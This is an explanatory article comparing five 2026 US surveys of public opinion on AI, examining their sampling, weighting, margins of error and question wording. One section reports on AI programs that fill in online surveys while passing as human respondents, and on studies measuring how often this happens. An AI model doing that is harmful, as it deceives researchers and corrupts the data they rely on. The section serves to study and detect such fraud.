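# Americans' views of AI: the five surveys compared by Our World in Data

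## What Our World in Data compared, and how it chose the surveys

In each of five US surveys from 2026, more people gave a negative answer about artificial intelligence (AI) than a positive one. Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) shows the five results in a single chart. The chart appeared on 16 November on Our World in Data, a free website founded by Roser and owned by the non-profit Global Change Data Lab. Researchers at the University of Oxford contribute the content, which covers more than 120 topics, including poverty, climate change and AI, according to the site's *About* page.

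Surveys should be a better guide to Americans' views of AI than online arguments, because the people who argue online do not represent the country. But Roser worried about relying on any one survey, since answers can shift a good deal when a pollster changes a few words or offers a different list of replies. Roser therefore compared several good recent surveys that had asked about AI in different ways. The wording did affect the results. When a pollster offered a middle answer, such as "equally concerned and excited", many people chose it and few chose the positive side. Yet to Roser's surprise, negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Roser also argues that strong feelings about AI are mostly negative, that worry extends to human survival and is common in both parties, and that the industry must take this worry more seriously if it wants the public's trust.

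The surprise is understandable. *What does the public think about AI?*, a report from the AI governance institute GovAI, reviewed the earlier literature and found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or more negative, with expectations perhaps leaning towards concern. Roser's five results all fall on the same side, which is a much firmer pattern. Some of the difference may come from the later date of Roser's surveys, and some from the kind of survey Roser included.

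These are the five, with the dates and sample sizes that Roser lists:

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | How people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Online panel, a few by telephone |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Online panel |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Telephone |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Online panel |
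| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Online panel |

A panel is a standing group of people who take surveys repeatedly.

Roser included only surveys based on probability samples, according to an endnote. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list or set of numbers that covers nearly the whole population, and people cannot sign themselves up. Roser adds that all five pollsters weight their results to match US adults and publish their questions and results in full, so readers can check what people heard or read before they answered. The rule excludes a great many polls, but it does not determine which of the remaining ones go into the chart. Roser describes the selection as "a range of recent high-quality surveys", so others of the same standard may exist that are not in the chart.

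### Drawing a sample at random

According to its *Methodology* page, Quinnipiac University Poll calls telephone numbers that a supplier generates at random, so it can reach unlisted numbers as well as listed ones. Live interviewers call mostly in the evening and try a number at least three times if nobody answers. On a landline, they ask for the adult in the household who has the next birthday, so that the sample doesn't overrepresent people who tend to answer the phone. Most interviews now take place on mobile phones, which accounted for 1,184 of the 1,316 interviews in the May 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

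The other four pollsters used panels whose members they, or the panel's owner, had recruited at random, mostly by post. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes how this worked for the survey that Roser used. Pew picks households at random from the Postal Service's file of home addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Each household gets a letter with an advance reward, and the adult with the next birthday is again the one asked to take a survey. Pew may then invite people who answer this first survey to join the panel. For each later survey, it draws a random sample of panel members. In June 2026 it invited 4,069 of them, and 3,488 answered, all but 126 online. Pew paid them between $5 and $20 each, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach.

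Ipsos recruited its KnowledgePanel by random dialling until 2009, when it switched to postal addresses because more and more households had only mobile phones (Ipsos, 2026). An online panel would otherwise leave out people who are not online, and that gap would matter more than usual in a survey about AI. Ipsos gives members without internet access a tablet and a connection, according to *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025). Pew interviews some of its members by telephone instead.

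People volunteer for an opt-in poll, usually online and for a reward, and often after seeing a banner ad or social media post. The pollster can make the volunteers resemble the country in age or education, but it did not choose them and cannot calculate anyone's chance of ending up in the sample. Roser leaves such polls out, and Langer explains that ABC News does not accept them either.

### Bogus answers and AI programs

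As a warning, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov ran it in December 2023, and Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts that the result made international news. The following month Pew asked 5,140 members of its own panel the same question, with the same wording and format. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. On abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll wanted it always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

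Pew Research Center's explanation, in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), is that many of the "young people" in the opt-in poll were bogus respondents, who click through a survey with as little effort as possible to collect the reward. They tend to say yes, which inflates estimates of any opinion that few people hold. Many also seem to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to pass screening questions and qualify for the reward, though Pew is unsure why. In a 2022 opt-in survey, Pew asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no one is. Among those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who called themselves Hispanic.

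The Holocaust poll is close to a worst case, since it combined a rare opinion with an age group that bogus respondents like to claim. An opt-in poll would not necessarily get Americans' overall view of AI wrong. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods at Pew, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that both kinds of poll may give similar results for all adults' opinion on a topic such as the president's performance. The problems would arise in comparisons of young and old, which pollsters like to make on AI, and in rare answers. Some of the most favourable answers attract only a few per cent of people, so a small number of careless clicks could double them.

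Our World in Data has been less strict about choosing surveys elsewhere. Its article *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) updates charts based on two recurring YouGov surveys, because few other pollsters have repeated the same questions about AI over several years. That compromise is reasonable for following a trend, but Roser wanted to know the current level of opinion and had better samples to choose from.

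In November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a study that gives a further reason to be wary of polls that anyone can join. The study is about an AI program that completes surveys on its own. In the abstract, which is on the DC Sociological Society's page *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

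How often such programs take surveys is disputed. Andrew Gordon and colleagues checked about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and judged that fewer than 1% contained text a human had probably not written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026). The figure was 16% for a thirteenth company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though Gordon thought older scripted bots were the more likely cause there. But Gordon works for Prolific, the survey company that paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not test the tool.

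In a later study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) established a better baseline by first giving their survey to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail tests meant to catch machines. With the five best tests, the failure rate was 2.4%. On seven online platforms, it ranged from 6% on Prolific, statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The seven platforms did not include YouGov, so the figures do not necessarily apply to the polls that newspapers commission.

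Zhang and colleagues also asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people interviewed in person. Once the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. On this question, at least, the suspect responses made people look friendlier to AI than they were.

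Members of a probability panel can also get a chatbot to answer for them, but Kennedy says they would earn too little for this to become an industry. Someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece, could in theory make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns about $11 for each, so a cheat could make at most about $22 a month.

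### Refusals and dropouts

Random selection settles whom the pollster asks. It cannot make them answer, and most do not. In Pew's June survey the losses went like this: 12% of the people Pew originally approached answered the recruitment survey; 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel; 40% of those who joined were still active by June 2026; and 86% of the members who received this particular survey completed it. Multiplied together,

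0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 people for every 100 at the start. The 86% on its own would give a very flattering picture. Another well-regarded panel does somewhat better without changing the story: for a survey in May 2026 AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported 6.6%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do. Somebody who distrusts technology may be more likely to throw away a letter about an online panel, in which case the panels would understate hostility to AI. The bias could also run the other way, and there is no official count of opinions on AI to check against. On matters where outside figures do exist, the record is decent. Ipsos (2026) cites a 2023 study that found KnowledgePanel differed from such benchmarks by an average of 3.3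 percentage points, though it also mentions a worry across the industry that people's politics may affect who joins panels and who answers. An error of 3 points would not erase a 20-point lead but could erase a narrow one. Quinnipiac's poll also leaned negative, and because it reached people by telephone rather than through a panel, it should not be affected by whatever is peculiar to people who join panels.

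### Weighting and the margin of error

Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of those who answered, the pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else a little less than once. Pew weights by many characteristics together, including age, education, race, region, religion, party and the 2024 vote. It also weights by how often people use the internet, which is sensible in a survey about AI. Weighting works to the extent that the under-30s who answered resemble those who did not. If they differ, counting them twice gives more weight to unrepresentative answers. Kennedy says that bad weighting has made some recent election polls very inaccurate even though their samples were random.

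The margin of error deals with a different problem, the luck of the draw. It is the range within which chance in sampling would place the result 95 times in 100. For one answer with share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

It is widest when *p* is 50%, and pollsters usually publish that figure. For 1,000 people it comes to about ±3.1 percentage points.

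Weighting widens the margin of error because a few heavily weighted respondents can shift the result. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect, and dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews are about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. A sample of 790 has a margin of ±3.5 points, in line with the ±3.48 that Annenberg published. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a margin of ±3.3 points, so by the same arithmetic its 1,397 interviews are equivalent to about 880. None of these figures accounts for refusals or question wording, as Pew Research Center stresses in *5 key things to know about the margin of error*.

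For Roser's claim the published margin is also the wrong one to use. It applies to one percentage, and the claim is about the gap between two, negative and positive, from the same sample. If chance puts too many people on the negative side, it probably puts too few on the positive side, and the gap swings by more than either share. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, show how to work out the right margin. Give every respondent who chose the first answer a score of 1, everyone who chose the second a score of −1, and the rest 0. The average score is the gap, *p*₁ − *p*₂. The average of the squared scores is *p*₁ + *p*₂, because both 1 and −1 square to 1. The variance is the second quantity minus the square of the first, so the margin on the gap is

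1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*).

Le and colleagues point out that this is exact only for simple random samples. The proper calculation for a weighted survey needs the individual responses and statistical software, but using the effective sample size for *n* gives a fair approximation.

If 45% of people in a poll choose the negative answer and 43% the positive one, with an effective sample of 1,000, the margin of error on the gap is 1.96 × √(0.8796/1,000), or about ±6 points. The 0.8796 is the sum of the two shares (0.88) minus the square of their difference (0.0004). The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in favour of the positive side to 8 points in favour of the negative, so the result is best described as a tie. A middle answer reduces the margin because it takes people away from both sides. If the split is 30% to 20%, with everyone else in the middle or undecided,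 the margin falls to about ±4.3 points, and the 10-point lead is well beyond what chance would produce.

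## Pew: more concerned than excited

The Pew Research Center survey at the top of Roser's chart polled 3,488 adults in June 2026. Of these, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI, 9% felt more excited than concerned, 37% felt both equally, and 1% gave no answer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.8 points for a single percentage. By Le and colleagues' method, the margin on the 43-point gap between the concerned and the excited is about ±2.3 points, so the gap is far too wide to be an accident of sampling.

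Pew Research Center asks, "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life ..." People can answer "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew randomizes the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from coming first, and always puts "equally" last.

Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, but it doesn't on this question. Telephone interviewers will still record a "don't know" if someone volunteers it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that around 20% of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions. Here, the same people have to pick a side, choose "equally" or leave the question blank, and hardly anyone leaves it blank. So some of the 37% who chose "equally" are probably undecided or indifferent, rather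 than torn between two strong feelings.

### From two to one to more than five to one

Pew has asked about concern and excitement six times. The last column of the table shows the negative-to-positive ratio, the percentage who are more concerned divided by the percentage who are more excited.

| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 2.1 |
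| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 2.5 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 5.2 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 5.8 |

Roser writes that the ratio was about two to one in 2021 and is more than five to one now. Both figures are right, but most of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, by which time the ratio had passed five to one. Concern rose by 14 points over those months, out of a total rise of 15. Excitement fell more gradually, by 3 points before that period, 5 points during it and 1 point since.

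The total has hardly moved since 2023. Concern rose by 2 points between 2025 and 2026, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±2.4 points, so the rise may be due to chance. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows, however, that concern has kept climbing among adults under 30, whereas most of the rise among older people came in the first two years.

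The ratio makes small changes look large because so few people are on the excited side. It rose from 4.6 in 2024 to 5.8 in 2026, though concern rose by only 1 percentage point and excitement fell by 2. Rounding also affects the ratio. A published 9% can be anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, so the unrounded ratio in the 2026 sample lies between 5.4 and 6.2. The gap in percentage points is a steadier measure, and it grew from 40 to 43.

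### The different wording in 2021

Pew asked a slightly different question in 2021. It first told people that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how the increased use of these programs made them feel. Roser mentions this in an endnote and adds that Pew treats the results as one trend.

The old wording could plausibly have kept concern down, since a computer program that recognises speech sounds fairly harmless. But people still read almost the same definition before answering in the December 2022 survey. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023) shows that the question itself used the newer phrase "artificial intelligence (AI)", while the definition had moved to the previous question, about how much people had heard about AI.

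Concern was 38%, compared with 37% under the old wording. Excitement fell from 18% to 15%, slightly more than chance would readily produce. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022) reports a margin of error of ±1.6 points for the 10,260 adults in the 2021 survey. If the slightly larger 2022 survey was about as precise, the margin on the change in excitement is roughly ±1.7 points. The new wording may explain the drop, or people may have become less excited. A real change in concern and an effect of the wording may also have cancelled each other out. To find out, Pew would have had to give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

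None of this affects the big jump. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023) shows that the August 2023 survey used the same question as the December 2022 survey, with the same definition and the same question before it. Both surveys were entirely online. Pew added a few telephone interviews only after June 2024, when concern had already levelled off. A cautious reader could start the series in December 2022 and say that the ratio has gone from 2.5 to 5.8.

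Pew Research Center (2025) still opened its AI questions with a definition in June 2025, but the questions it has published from June 2026 don't include one. Pew may have dropped the definition, but the results barely changed.

### ChatGPT as a possible cause

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious possible cause of the 14-point rise. Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023) notes that Pew's December survey began less than two weeks later, well before OpenAI released its more powerful GPT-4 model. That survey therefore roughly measures opinion before the chatbot boom, while the August 2023 survey came eight months into it. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, Alec Tyson, then an associate director of research at Pew, called the rise "a notable shift in public opinion".

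By then, the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI had risen from 26% to 33%. But figures in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* show that greater awareness can't by itself explain the rise in concern. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with about 39% of those who had heard a little. If people had simply heard more and come to think like those who had already heard a lot, concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, it rose to 47% among those who had heard a lot and to 58% among those who had heard a little.

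Perhaps what people heard about AI had changed. Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld that Americans mostly see negative headlines about AI. He also thought that people had "very different technologies" in mind in 2021. This matters for reading the whole series, because someone who thought of voice assistants in 2021 and of ChatGPT in 2023 could have given two different answers without changing their mind.

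There is some support for both ideas. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI after ChatGPT's launch, and more negative coverage. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports on two surveys in Switzerland, each of about 1,500 people, that asked whether they would accept AI in seven kinds of decision. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven between early 2022 and mid-2023. A similar shift in another country makes a purely American explanation, such as US politics, less likely.

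By contrast, *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found mostly positive views of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It also found that interest in AI rose dramatically after ChatGPT's release, but that overall sentiment did not shift significantly. These findings are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks, because people who post about AI are not representative.

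ChatGPT and the publicity that followed it are the most likely explanation for the rise in concern, but the evidence is mainly the timing. Pew did not ask the question between December and August, so nobody can tell whether concern jumped in January or rose gradually until the summer. There was also no comparison group of Americans who had missed the news about AI.

### The reasons people give

In 2021 Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was job loss (19%), followed by privacy, surveillance or hacking (16%) and the loss of human connection and qualities (12%), according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). Another 8% feared that AI would become too powerful, and 8% that people would misuse it. Among those who were more excited, the most common reason was that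 they expected AI to make life and society better (31%).

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report a similar exercise from June 2025. This time Pew put the question to the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. The most common worry (27%) was that AI would erode human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. One schoolteacher feared that children would lose their curiosity and ability to solve problems. Others worried about the difficulty of telling what is real (18%), people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime or other malicious uses (11%).

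Pew's 2021 and 2025 answers can't show whether Americans' worries have shifted from their jobs to their minds, because Pew asked different people a different question each time. In 2021 it asked why AI in daily life concerned them, and in 2025 why they thought its risks to society were high. In the June 2026 survey, 71% of adults still expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. In both 2021 and 2025, each reason came from less than a third of the worried people, so a company or government that dealt with only one would leave most of the concern in place.

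### Concern and opposition

Pew's question compares people's concern and excitement about the growing use of AI in daily life. It doesn't measure how strong either feeling is, so someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. It also doesn't show whether people want less AI or think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A patient about to have an operation, for example, may well be more concerned than excited and still want the operation.

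Many Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI would still let it help them. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited, while 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks and 27% would not let it help at all. Even if that entire 27% belonged to the concerned half, 23% of all adults would be both more concerned than excited and willing to accept AI's help. That is at least 46% of the concerned group, and the true share is probably higher because some of the people who refused help presumably were not in that group.

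People also distinguish AI's benefits from its risks when Pew asks about each. Only 18% rated the benefits for society as low or very low, far fewer than the 50% who were more concerned than excited, and 15% rated both benefits and risks as high. Specific uses can also be popular. In the 2021 survey, 57% said they would be excited about AI that did household chores.

Part of the concern may be about a lack of control. In 2025, 61% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 57% felt they had little or no control over whether it was used at all. Someone who chooses to ask a chatbot for a recipe may still resent having to use one for customer service.

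Chatbot use has grown, while concern about AI has stayed level over about the same period. The share of adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), and roughly a quarter of adults now use one every day. Pew changed the chatbot question between those years (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

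But the 52% reflects more than nervousness about something people expect to turn out well. Only 13% of adults in 2025 would let AI help them a lot. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. Negative expectations still outnumbered positive ones by 2.5 to 1, though that is less than half the ratio Roser quotes.

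## Gallup and Bentley University: more harm than good, with "equal amounts" on offer

In May 2026, 39% of US adults thought that AI does more harm than good, 9% thought that it does more good than harm, and a majority, 52%, chose "equal amounts". The figures come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), an article on the yearly survey about business and society that the polling firm runs with Bentley University.

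Gallup surveyed 3,270 members of its online panel, whom it recruits by random telephone calls and by post (Gallup, 2024). The question begins, "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence...", and respondents choose one of three endings: more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. The three published shares add up to 100% every year, so there is no separate figure for people who don't know.

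Pew asks how people feel about AI, whereas Gallup asks them to judge what it does. Gallup's question is also in the present tense, so someone who expects AI to do great damage in ten years but sees little damage today could truthfully choose "equal amounts".

The 2025 survey of 3,007 adults had a margin of error of ±2.8 points (Gallup, 2025). If the 2026 survey was as precise for its size, the 30-point gap between harm and good has a margin of about ±3.4 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

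### Back to the level of 2023

The net score in the last column is the positive percentage minus the negative percentage.

| Survey | More harm (%) | Equal amounts (%) | More good (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 40 | 50 | 10 | −30 |
| April–May 2024 | 31 | 56 | 13 | −18 |
| May 2025 | 31 | 57 | 12 | −19 |
| May 2026 | 39 | 52 | 9 | −30 |

The share who see more harm than good fell by 9 points in one year, held steady the next, and then rose by 8 points. The fall and the rise are both well beyond their margins of error, roughly ±2.6 and ±3.7 points respectively. The latest drop in the share who see more good than harm, from 12% to 9%, is only slightly larger than its margin.

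Gallup says attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement. On this question, all the improvement came in the first of those years. Gallup also notes that people have not become more comfortable with AI as they have become more familiar with it. 70% now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The downturn was sharpest among adults under 30, and more people than before expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. These findings don't establish what caused the change in mood.

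Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that people who said they knew more about AI were generally less concerned about its effects. But even among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 31% saw more harm than good and 22% saw the reverse.

Pew found hardly any of this fall and rise, with concern staying between 50% and 52% throughout. Gallup's high starting point seems reliable, because Monmouth University (2023) got similar answers to a similar question early that year, with 9% saying AI would do more good than harm to society and 46% choosing equal amounts. Perhaps people came to think better of AI's effects for a while without becoming less uneasy about it. Pew and Gallup both found opinion in 2026 about where it was in 2023.

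### How a middle answer changes the result

Researchers use split-sample experiments to measure the effect of offering a middle answer. They randomly divide a sample in half and ask both halves the same question, but offer the middle answer to only one. Because the split is random, any difference larger than sampling error must come from the wording.

Offering a middle answer makes many more people choose it. The share choosing it rose by 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments by Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman, and by 15 to 49 points in another series by Graham Kalton and colleagues. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews both. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes one of the Presser and Schuman questions, which was whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay as they were. When interviewers did not offer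 "the same as now", they still accepted it from anyone who volunteered it, but far fewer people gave that answer.

It is less clear which side loses more people to the middle. Presser and Schuman found that both sides shrank in proportion, which would leave the negative-to-positive ratio unchanged. But this did not hold in two of the three relevant experiments by Kalton's team, and later experiments also had conflicting results. A pollster therefore can't assume that the people in the middle would divide the same way as everyone else.

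Without the middle answer, "equal amounts", Gallup's result would depend on how the 52% who chose it divided. If they divided in the same proportions as the people who took a side, 81% would say more harm and 19% more good. If they divided evenly, the result would be 65% to 35%. For a tie, 79% of them (41 of the 52 points) would have to say more good.

Some evidence suggests that the middle group leans positive. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer: 44% said harm, 38% said good and 18% gave no opinion. A month later, Gallup found 31% for harm and 12% for good, with 57% choosing the middle answer. The positive share was 26 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, while the negative share was 13 points higher. But this was not a split-sample experiment. Quinnipiac asked by telephone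 and about people's own lives, and either difference could have affected the answers.

Removing the "equal amounts" option would not necessarily make the results more accurate. In *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020), Wang and Krosnick examined four types of question in six telephone surveys. For questions with "about equally" as the middle answer, which resemble Gallup's, they found that leaving that answer out reduced the quality of the data.

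### What people mean by "equal amounts"

Like Pew's "equally concerned and excited", Gallup's middle answer probably attracts some people who are undecided, indifferent or want to avoid the question, as well as those who have weighed AI's benefits and harms and found them about equal. The wording of a middle answer affects which of these people choose it. *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020) notes that such an answer can express indifference or mixed feelings.

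*Middle alternatives revisited* describes a 2008 British survey that asked people what they meant when they chose a middle answer. Interviewers asked each of 3,113 adults one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. People who chose the "neither/nor" answer then had to say whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no opinion at all. On the three questions respectively, 16%, 13% and 25% said they had a middle opinion, while 65%, 66% and 53% said they had no opinion. The rest said that neither description fitted.

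The researchers think many people chose the middle answer to avoid admitting ignorance. People who hid a "don't know" this way tended to be more interested in politics or science than those who said it openly, though on nanotechnology the difference was not quite statistically significant. In a second survey, which repeated two of the questions, adding "don't know" as an option did not make the middle answer any less popular.

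Gallup's middle group probably contains far fewer people without an opinion, because the British researchers deliberately picked obscure topics, while most Americans say they know at least something about AI. The wording also differs. Someone with no view of the European Commission can truthfully answer that they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it, but "equal amounts of harm and good" is a claim about what AI does. When Presser and Schuman offered middle answers that took a definite position, "don't know" answers fell by only about 2 points on average.

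Still, some people probably choose Gallup's middle answer because they are unsure. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years and offered both a middle answer and "not sure". The middle answer was chosen by 31%, and 13% were not sure. Pew's question was different from Gallup's, but the results suggest that fewer people choose a middle answer when they can say they are not sure.

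Gallup's 2024 results offer another clue. Among people who thought AI did more harm than good, 55% did not trust businesses at all to use it responsibly. Among those who thought it did more good, the figure was 16%, and among all adults it was 33%. With 31% of adults on the negative side, 13% on the positive side and 56% in the middle, the share of the middle group with no trust at all must have been about

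(0.33 − 0.31 × 0.55 − 0.13 × 0.16)/0.56 ≈ 0.25.

So the people in the middle were closer to AI's supporters than to its critics on this point, although the same calculation implies that about 72% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. These figures are averages, and a mixture of undeclared critics and supporters could produce the same ones as a group of people with balanced views. But the figures make it unlikely that most of the middle group were critics who didn't want to take a side.

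Roser's claim that more Americans are negative than positive is therefore correct for this survey. But most Americans did not say that AI does more harm than good, since 61% chose one of the other two answers. Gallup blurred this difference in its 2025 report with the heading "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", although 57% had said it did equal amounts of both. Because the people who answered "equal amounts" can be counted with either side, an AI company could accurately advertise that 61% of Americans think AI does at least as much good as harm, while a critic could cite the 91% who think it does at least as much harm as good. Most of the people in each group are those who answered "equal amounts".

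The small positive share doesn't seem unique to Gallup. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), a majority of Americans called AI's current impact on society mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Pew and Monmouth found similarly small positive shares.

### Trust in businesses that use AI

Gallup also asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The possible answers are "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all", with no middle option. The share with at least some trust was 21% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. The latest drop is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about ±3.5 points.

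Some of that drop may reflect a less favorable view of business in general. Over the same year, the share of adults who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives fell from 65% to 61%, according to Gallup (2026). But general distrust of businesses can't fully explain the low trust in their use of AI, since 41% trusted them to act in society's best interest, 14 points more than trusted them to use AI responsibly.

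In 2024, Gallup asked people to pick up to two things that businesses could do to reduce their concerns about AI. 57% picked openness about how businesses use AI, and no other option got more than 34%. Gallup did not test whether greater openness would reduce those concerns.

People are more likely to take a side on a specific business use of AI than on AI as a whole, where more than half chose the middle answer. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that, when asked about companies that use AI to create advertisements, 49% of adults had a negative view and 19% a positive one, leaving about a third for the middle answer, "neither".

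### AI compared with people

In 2023, Gallup asked whether AI performed each of nine tasks better than, worse than or about as well as a person. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola, 2023) reports that majorities thought AI was at least as good as people at choosing what users see online (68%), recommending products (65%) and helping students with their coursework (60%). But 69% thought it was worse at recommending whom a company should hire, 68% at driving a car and 62% at giving medical advice (Gallup, 2023).

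Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than a person fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice, but barely changed for hiring. Most of those who changed their minds about the first three tasks now thought AI was about as good as a person, not better. The share who thought AI did more harm than good hardly changed, going from 40% to 39%, even though opinions of its abilities had improved.

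Gallup wrote in 2026 that Americans still believed AI performed worse than people on every task it had asked about in both years. Yet in 2023, 40% thought AI was worse than a person at helping students, 26% thought it was better, and about 34% thought it was the same. "Worse" was more common than "better", but counting the middle answer, 60% thought AI was at least as good as a person.

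## Quinnipiac: good or harm in daily life, asked by telephone

In March 2026, 55% of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Another 34% expected more good than harm, and 11% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, while Pew and Gallup each offered one and found a positive share of 9%.

The Quinnipiac poll is the only one of Roser's five conducted by telephone. Live interviewers surveyed 1,397 adults, and the share who answered harm was 21 points larger than the share who answered good. The poll's margin of error is ±3.3 points. By Le and colleagues' method, the margin for the gap between the two answers is about ±6 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

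Interviewers asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in "your day-to-day life". They recorded "don't know" only if someone volunteered it. People who thought the good and harm would balance out had to pick a side or decline to answer.

Someone who fears what AI will do to the country but finds a chatbot handy at home could truthfully answer "more good", so the question probably draws relatively favorable answers about AI. When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 about AI's effect on people personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive, a much narrower gap than for society. Quinnipiac also specified no time period, so "will do" could refer to next year or to the rest of someone's life.

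Roser charts the March result, although the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated the question in September. The September result was similar, at 53% harm and 34% good.

### The change since April 2025

Quinnipiac had put the same question to 1,562 adults a year earlier.

| Survey | More harm (%) | More good (%) | No opinion (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44 | 38 | 18 | −6 |
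| March 2026 | 55 | 34 | 11 | −21 |

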